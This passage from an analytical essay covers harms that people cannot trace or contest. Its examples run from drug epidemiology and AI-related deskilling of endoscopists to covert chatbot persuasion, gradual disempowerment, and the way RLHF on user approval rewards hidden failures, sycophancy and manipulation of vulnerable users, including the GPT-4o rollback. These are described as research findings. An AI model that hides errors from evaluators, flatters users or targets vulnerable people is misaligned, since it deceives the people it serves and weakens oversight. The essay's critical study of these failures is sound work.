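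The chemical has added 10,000 cases, but all 30,000 patients have the same disease, and no scan shows which of them would have stayed healthy. If nothing else distinguishes them, each has a one-in-three chance of being an extra case. In general, where RR is the relative risk,

share of extra cases = (RR − 1) / RR

which here gives 0.5 / 1.5, or one third.

| Relative risk | Total cases | Extra cases | Chance that a given patient is an extra case |
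|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 22,000 | 2,000 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80% |

In a civil case, the patient must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the illness. Some American courts have taken this to mean a relative risk above 2, where the formula passes 50%. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 ruling about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, it was more likely than not the cause of any given case. Under that rule, a company whose chemical has a relative risk of 1.5 could make 10,000 people ill without any of them being able to prove it.

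The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed paying each patient in proportion to the probability that the company caused their illness. All 30,000 would receive a third of full damages, so the company would pay the equivalent of full damages for 10,000 cases. The drawback is that nobody would get full compensation, and 20,000 people would receive money for an illness they would have had anyway. Courts have been reluctant to adopt the idea.

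### Why the formula can understate causation

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object, more basically, that the formula doesn't in general give the probability that the exposure caused a patient's illness. It counts only people who would otherwise have stayed healthy throughout the study. As *Causal models in epidemiology* explains, it can't account for people who would have fallen ill eventually but did so sooner because of the exposure. Suppose a woman develops asthma at 35 because of an allergen at work, and would otherwise have developed it at 50. The allergen made her ill fifteen years earlier, but a study that ends when she is 60 records one case of asthma either way.

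Greenland and Robins call anyone whose disease the exposure helped to cause an etiologic case. According to *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, she counts as an excess case only if she would otherwise have remained free of the disease until the end of the study. The formula estimates the share of excess cases, while a court wants to know about etiologic ones. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that courts treat an exposure as a cause if the illness would otherwise have happened later or not at all. By that definition,

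probability of causation = (extra cases + hastened cases) / all cases among the exposed

If the chemical hastened the disease in 10,000 of the 20,000 people who would have had it anyway, the probability that it harmed any given patient is 20,000 / 30,000, or two thirds, and she ought to win her case. If it hastened the disease in all 20,000, the probability is 100%. The count of 30,000 patients is consistent with any probability from one third to 100%.

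*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives a small example in which the formula fails completely. Two exposed people each have an unexposed twin. In one pair, both twins die during the study, but the exposed twin dies earlier because of the exposure. In the other pair, both survive. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, even though the exposure caused the only death among the exposed.

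Schachtman Law replies that such objections may be true, but the party claiming causation still has to prove it. If there is serious evidence that the timing matters, researchers can study the affected subgroup and calculate its relative risk. This is a defensible rule about who should lose when evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that the real probability is a third. Patients will also find the burden very hard to meet, because estimating how many cases an exposure has hastened requires a biological model of how the disease progresses, and Höfler observes that such models are rarely available.

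### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Two drug disasters show how much the appearance of a harm affects whether people trace it to its cause. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Some of their babies were born with severely shortened or missing limbs. The condition was so rare that many doctors had never seen it, and several cases in one city were enough to alarm people. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg who had questioned the mothers, warned the manufacturer, which withdrew the drug within weeks. In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride also came to suspect the drug after seeing cases among his own patients.

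If a drug makes a malformation a hundred times more common, the formula gives a 99% chance that the drug is responsible for any given case. The mothers also had to remember only a few months back. Even so, recognising the cause took about four years, and the drug injured thousands of children in that time.

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx from 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks. Many people who took it were older and had arthritis, and heart attacks are common at that age. A doctor whose patient had one could attribute it to smoking or high blood pressure, and would often have been right.

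The evidence against Vioxx came from clinical trials. In one published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on another painkiller, naproxen. But the trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart. A later trial, testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, compared it with a placebo. Of 1,287 people on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

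The relative risk was 1.92 after allowing for how long the researchers followed each patient. The formula turns this into a probability of 48%, just below the level a court would require, so any patient who relied on that figure alone would lose. Thousands sued anyway, using the trial and other evidence, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims.

Most of the harms that AI systems might cause are already common for other reasons, which makes them hard to trace. People lose jobs, doctors miss diagnoses and couriers crash vans without any software being involved. If a routing program that maximises deliveries per hour raised couriers' accident rate by half, two thirds of the injured couriers would probably have crashed anyway, and all of them would remember the rain or the other driver rather than the program.

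### A growth the doctor missed

A medical study suggests that AI could harm patients whom no AI system has examined. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer over many years. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who were used to this help performed without it.

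Four centres in Poland introduced such a tool in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while the doctors got used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards on days without AI.

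At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did. They told 503 patients that they had found none. If AI caused the drop, about one in thirteen of those 503 had an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found, but no patient can know whether she is one of the 39. If she develops cancer ten years later, she will have no reason to think of software that was switched off on the day of her appointment, and no automated decision about her to contest.

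Her doctor could easily have missed the change too. On average, each doctor performed about 34 colonoscopies without AI in the later period. At the old rate, a doctor would find adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight. The number varies by more than that from one quarter to the next by chance alone.

The drop may have had other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could explain it. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The doctors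 may plausibly have been more tired from a heavier workload, since the study counted 795 colonoscopies before the tool arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI combined.

It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. Patients averaged almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). But advanced adenomas are uncommon, so a study of this size could have missed a moderate change.

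A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

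| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from where they had started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Relying on AI may therefore weaken a doctor's attention only while she keeps using it.

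The Norwegian result has weaknesses as well. The inexperienced doctors took about a year and a half to move from the first phase to the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 colonoscopies or fewer after the AI was removed. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out that learning over such a long period complicates that result too. On balance, the evidence for a permanent loss of skill is weak. A temporary loss would still matter to patients, because hospitals that adopt AI normally keep using it, and their doctors will sometimes have to work without it.

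### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A person whose opinion has shifted may be unable to trace the cause, much like the patient with a common illness, because people also change their minds for ordinary reasons. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far a chatbot could move its users' opinions without telling them. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

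Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect is so small that it may not be real. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone would typically make two of them differ by about 0.04 standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's initial beliefs. The true effect could be zero or a few times larger than the estimate. The chatbot also waited for users to raise the topic, so many may have read few of its arguments. A more insistent chatbot might persuade more people, but users would be more likely to notice the persuasion.

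This is mostly good news for contestation, because the method that worked was the one users could see. Someone in an open argument with a chatbot knows what it is trying to do and can close the window. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assigned people to conversations that a chatbot can't force anyone to have.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, gives a broader reason for calm. In a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, AI models moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies. This is a good argument against large effects but a poor one against a one-point effect, which would be hard to see in ordinary data because an opinion poll of 1,000 people has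 a margin of error of about three points. If a chatbot used by 40 million voters pushed all of them in the same direction, a one-point effect would change the views of 400,000 people, who would each remember making up their own minds.

### Losing influence a little at a time

A poll can compare people who used the chatbot with people who didn't, but some writers fear a loss that would affect everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a disaster from which humanity would never recover, even without a hostile AI system or a sudden leap in capability. They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, they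 argue, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to look after their interests. Ordinary incentives could be enough to cause this, as each organisation adopts AI to keep up with the others.

Suppose an insurer replaces a hundred claims clerks with an AI system. A clerk knows she has lost her job and may be able to contest the dismissal. But the dismissals also make her government very slightly less dependent on taxes from wages. She can't feel that change, and nobody decided to make it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. Like each of Parfit's torturers, the insurer makes an imperceptible contribution, though it has a respectable reason for acting.

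Pooling cases would help less here than it does with a disease. The researchers who studied Vioxx had a placebo group, but no society is identical to ours except for having no AI. Researchers could compare a society with its own past or with countries that adopt AI more slowly, but many other things would also differ.

People would eventually notice if things went badly enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, describes a pathway in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, institutions would by then have little need of the people complaining, and so little reason to respond to their complaints.

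*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for relying on the assumption that AI technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness because AI development depends on the society it is supposed to be weakening. Data centres need investors, electricity and planning permission, and AI companies need customers with money. If millions of people lost their incomes but could still vote, they could well slow the technology down, and the gradual decline would become an open political conflict.

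That makes the predicted ending less likely, but people could still lose a lot of influence before such a conflict began. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to know how fast this would happen, and they call for more research and data collection. Until a conflict begins, most of the individual steps may look like improvements. If the insurer's AI system pays claims in a day and the clerks used to take a month, customers have no obvious reason to object.

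## Harms that feel like good service

The insurer might even ask its customers to rate the service. Suppose its AI system pays a woman $2,000 within a day, when her policy entitled her to $3,000. The letter mentions only the $2,000, and she gives the service five stars. Her rating then counts in favour of handling more claims this way.

Operators usually get no feedback about a harm that nobody notices, but they get positive feedback about one that feels like good service. If an operator trains its system on customers' ratings, the system may do more harm as its scores improve.

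An output can win such approval by hiding its defects, as the insurer's letter does. It can also change the judgement a person would use to assess it. If a chatbot convinces a man that he was right to shout at his brother, it also convinces him that its advice was good. The insurance customer would withdraw her five-star rating if she read her policy, but the man may know all the relevant facts and still be pleased with the advice.

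### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what this process leads to when evaluators see only part of what the AI did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log the evaluator reads.

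They compare policies, meaning ways of behaving. For a policy π, J(π) is the average true value of its results, and J_obs(π) is the average value they appear to have, given what the evaluator sees and what she believes about the rest. With enough comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Let Ē⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the results, and Ē⁻ the average amount by which she underrates them. Then

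J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy π_ref:

- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overrates the policy more, and it looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underrates the policy less, but its results are worse, because it gives up something valuable to make a good impression.

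Suppose an assistant backs up a woman's photographs, and the backup works 60% of the time. A working backup is worth 10 to her. A failure she hears about is worth 0, because she can try again. A hidden failure is worth −10, because she deletes the originals. When she sees no error message, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the backup worked and a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so by her estimate the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

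The assistant could report plainly, hide every failure, or report failures honestly but send a long proof of each success, which takes her 1 unit of time to read.

| Policy | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) | Overrating (Ē⁺) | Underrating (Ē⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report plainly | 6 | 4.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Hide failures | 2 | 8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Prove each success at length | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |

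RLHF trains the assistant to hide failures, which is the worst policy for the user. Compared with plain reporting, this is deceptive inflation. If the assistant had no way to hide messages, RLHF would train it to give long proofs instead, which is overjustification.

Being more suspicious would not solve her problem. If she thought a clean report meant success only 70% of the time, hiding failures would look worth 4 to her, and the long proofs would score higher. More trust would make the problem worse. If she had only ever used an honest assistant, she would have correctly learned that a clean report meant certain success, so hiding failures would look worth 10. Her feedback would be reliable if she knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

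The paper's main theorem is that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways for training to go wrong here. Let π* be a truly best policy that RLHF would not choose, and π_obs a policy that RLHF would choose but that isn't truly best. If what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. Since π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, J_obs − J must be larger for π_obs. That difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so π_obs must have a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻ or both.

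The proof holds even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It doesn't establish how often training goes wrong or how much people lose. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators usually prefer what they believe to be better, and they consider this assumption optimistic. In their experiments, simple agents trained by simulated evaluators switched between good and bad behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted.

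One remedy is to tell the training algorithm what the evaluator saw and believed. When Lang and colleagues did this in four test cases, the algorithm learned the best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF learned it in none. But developers rarely know what evaluators believe, and sometimes the feedback lacks the necessary information. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so no number of ratings can reveal that the user wants them left on.

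*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler step for some cases, showing the reward model only what the person saw. The model then can't attribute her approval to something she never knew about. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, instead train a second AI system to examine everything the first one did and report any deception.

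### Approval that rises without accuracy

Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with rewarding correct answers directly. Rewarding correctness made the models more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. Their approval of wrong answers also rose far less than it did after training on the imperfect reward. On general questions, the models trained for correctness often gave unconvincing explanations, so evaluators marked themselves as unsure.

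An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Real people may be harder to classify than simulated ones, but many describe their troubles at length, which gives a chatbot more evidence of who is vulnerable.

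### Advice that takes the user's side

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to affirm what users say or imply, even when that goes against the facts or good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training makes this tendency worse.

In their idealised model, training takes the answers a chatbot already gives and increases the weight of those with higher rewards. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in 70%. If training gives agreeing answers twice the weight of corrections, the share that agree rises to

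0.3 × 2 / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 46%

If p is the original share of agreeing answers, m₁ their average weight and m₀ the average weight of corrections, the general formula is

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Sycophancy therefore grows whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, but the change is small if the chatbot almost never agrees with false beliefs at first. If the starting share is 1%, doubling the weight raises the share only to 2%.

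An answer's weight in training grows exponentially with its reward, so a few flattering answers with very high rewards can outweigh many good corrections, even if corrections get higher rewards on average. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement and correction differently, and that this changed the chatbots' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

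*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first reported two experiments, with 1,604 people, on how flattering advice affects those who receive it. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

The researchers first measured how common flattery was in eleven leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

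In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattering replies.

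| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats and in the experiment that varied the tone, they also trusted the flattering AI more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described it as objective or fair. Labelling the advice as AI-written made people think less of it but didn't significantly weaken its effect on their judgement, so such a label would have done little to protect them.

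The main weakness is the lack of a neutral group. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took even neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic, and the experiments can't separate this from the effect of flattery. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers measured intentions straight after the advice, without following up on what people later did.

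In the live chats, the researchers had only the participant's account of a real quarrel, whereas the imagined quarrels came with an outside verdict that the person was in the wrong. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and a chatbot that told them so was right. The experiment shows that people like flattery and that it changes their judgement, but not which of the 800 participants were misled by it.

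### What users of Claude rated highly

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for similar effects in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading them. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For instance, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion, passed moral judgement on the user's partner, or wrote all of the user's messages in a romance.

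Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Distortion came most often from validating what the user already believed, and less often from outright invention.

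To see how users rated these conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just because people give more generous ratings when they talk about relationships.

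The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted against their own values in this way got fewer thumbs-up than average, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs got more. Most of the users who had taken up conspiracy theories or similar ideas still believed them, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Harmful conversations therefore got lower ratings when users had come to recognise the harm than when they hadn't.

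This evidence is observational. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer. The AI classifier also makes mistakes, although more than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's. Training also doesn't necessarily turn users' approval directly into worse behaviour. On 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, one of Anthropic's preference models, which rewards helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, did not make such answers much more or less common. It therefore neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor corrected for it.

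### What people click and what they say they want

Operators can sometimes find the problem by asking users a better question. Social media companies rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and viewing time, on the theory that people engage with what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested that theory on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

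In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

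Users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The ranking favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and its political tweets left readers feeling worse about that side. Most of these differences are small, and other studies have not found that ranking changes people's political attitudes over several months. Twitter's own tests had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a company that measured only time spent would not have noticed these problems.

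Replacing clicks with stated preferences helps, but it has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much as before towards the other side. A larger pool of tweets might have included more civil ones from the other side. Still, users' considered answers can reflect their biases as much as their clicks do.

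### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

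Before release, the update's results on the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation for it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI credits its own monitoring, which included user feedback. But users were also complaining publicly, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the withdrawal to those complaints. It is unclear how much the complaints contributed to the withdrawal, but they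 clearly helped expose a problem that the company's tests had missed.

Some of the most revealing complaints about the flattery came from people who saw through it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. The user could see the danger because the illness was invented, while someone who really had an eating disorder might have welcomed the same reply. Users could also compare the chatbot's replies with how they remembered it behaving a week earlier.

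With milder flattery, users have no such contrast. If OpenAI had made ChatGPT slightly more agreeable every month, each version would have seemed normal compared with the last, and users might have preferred it every time. The eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested were ordinary products, and most people who asked them about a quarrel would have had no critical answer to compare with the flattering one.

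OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that something went right, because people who got pleasant advice can give one just as easily as people who got good advice.

### Who decides that a satisfied person was harmed

The man who shouted at his brother might object that he asked for advice and liked what he got, and question what entitles a researcher to say that it harmed him.

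Felstiner and colleagues, whose account of disputes begins with a person naming an injury, call an experience injurious if the person it happens to disvalues it. The man with the chatbot values the advice, so he seems uninjured by that definition. But people can't disvalue an injury they haven't perceived, so anyone who counts such injuries needs another standard. Finding one is fairly easy for undiagnosed cancer, which patients would object to if they knew, and for unfair home loans, which a researcher can find by reading the contracts. It is harder for the man with the chatbot because he may never object, whatever he learns.

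Overruling a user for his own good would be paternalism. Sharma and colleagues share this worry, so they define disempowerment by the person's own values. They warn that an AI that substitutes its judgement for the user's can disempower him, even if it means well. They also accept that users may give high ratings because they have a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

One answer is to ask what people would want if they were better informed. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill argues, a passer-by may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. This reasoning fully answers the charge of paternalism when an output hides its defects. The woman with the failed backup wants her photographs, so telling her she has lost them doesn't impose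 anyone else's values on her.

Informed preferences give a less clear answer about flattery. The man might reconsider if he learned that the chatbot would have told his brother the same thing. But someone has to choose which facts to give him, and a skilful choice could lead him to almost any conclusion. *RLHS* (2025) suggests a more neutral procedure for training chatbots that advise people on decisions. Users, or AI models standing in for them, see a simulated outcome of their decision before they rate the advice. Training then no longer rewards the chatbot for making people overoptimistic, provided the simulation is realistic. In the man's case, the simulation would also have to include the reconciliation with his brother that might otherwise have happened.

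Later regret is better evidence in one respect, because the person judges the outcome by their own standards. When a user writes that he should have listened to his own intuition, we can believe him without a theory of wellbeing. But regret is an unreliable test, because people regret sensible decisions that turned out badly, and most of those whose false beliefs Claude had confirmed felt no regret. If harm required regret, a system could avoid doing harm by being more persuasive.

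That problem leads to the argument from adaptive preferences, which people form to fit their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrates these with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's indifference is poor evidence that he is better off without the grapes. Similarly, if a chatbot has taught someone to value constant agreement, her satisfaction with it is poor evidence that it serves her well.

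Taken too far, this argument would justify ignoring almost anyone, because outside influences shape everyone's preferences. A child whose parents make her take piano lessons may come to love the piano, and few people would say that her enjoyment shows she was harmed. Asking whether a person would have agreed to the change beforehand is an unreliable test, since the child might have refused. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining good behaviour for an AI that can influence the preferences people use to judge it. Each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

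None of these replies gives an outsider a general right to decide what is good for other people. But an operator can doubt a rating without overruling the person who gave it. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, and a company that stops training on thumbs-up data leaves its users free to ask for praise. The company has to choose some training signal, and choosing ratings is no more neutral than choosing accuracy.

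The charge of paternalism also overlooks the effects on people other than the user. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The man may be content with his chatbot, but his brother may still be waiting for an apology, and the brother can't give the conversation a negative rating because he never saw it.

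## Which wrong objectives never draw a challenge

The brother has nothing to contest, because the chatbot made no decision about him. The man who used it could complain, but he is pleased with it. If the developers trained the chatbot to please its users, they gave it a wrong objective that neither brother will challenge.

An operator who relies on challenges needs a way to recognise such objectives in advance. A misspecified objective can draw a successful individual challenge only if at least one of the people it harms is in this position:

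1. she can see that the system made a decision about her;
2. she has a comparator that shows she lost by it;
3. she can trace the loss to the system;
4. she has enough at stake to make a challenge worth the effort;
5. she can show that the decision breached a standard the reviewer accepts.

Even someone who can see a harm needs to appeal to a standard that the reviewer accepts. Without one, she can still complain, but the reviewer will reject her complaint and the system will stay as it is.

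An objective that meets all five conditions may still go unchallenged, since many people who could complain never do. But if an objective fails any of the conditions, the operator can't tell from a lack of complaints whether it does harm.

### Correct by the operator's own standard

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define what it means for an automated decision to be wrong. They start with something the decision-maker wants to know but can't observe yet, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Let Y be 1 if she will and 0 if she won't. They then distinguish three decisions about the same person, where 1 means approval:

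- The **normatively correct** decision equals Y. The lender approves exactly the people who will repay.
- The **epistemically correct** decision is 1 if P(Y = 1 | x) > τ. Here x stands for the applicant's true details, and τ is the lowest chance of repayment the lender will accept.
- The **actual** decision is 1 if the model's estimate is above τ, given the details the lender has on file.

Suppose the lender requires a more than 80% chance of repayment. A woman's true details give her a 90% chance, but her file wrongly includes an old debt, so the model estimates 60% and the lender refuses her. That refusal is epistemically incorrect. The lender also refuses a man whose true details give him a 70% chance. Refusing him is epistemically correct, because the lender judged the odds properly, but normatively incorrect, because he would have repaid.

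Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision. The person affected can show that her details are wrong, or she can add relevant evidence that the system left out, as a student accused of cheating might by producing her drafts. She can also point to disagreement among equally good models. If a lender could have built ten equally good models and three of them would have approved her, either the three or the seven must be mistaken. The lender has no reason to think its own model is one of the better ones, so there is at least a 30% chance that the refusal was epistemically incorrect.

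An explanation of the model is usually weaker evidence. A woman might learn that asking for a larger loan would have raised her score, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with expectations shows at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case, so the decision about her could still be correct.

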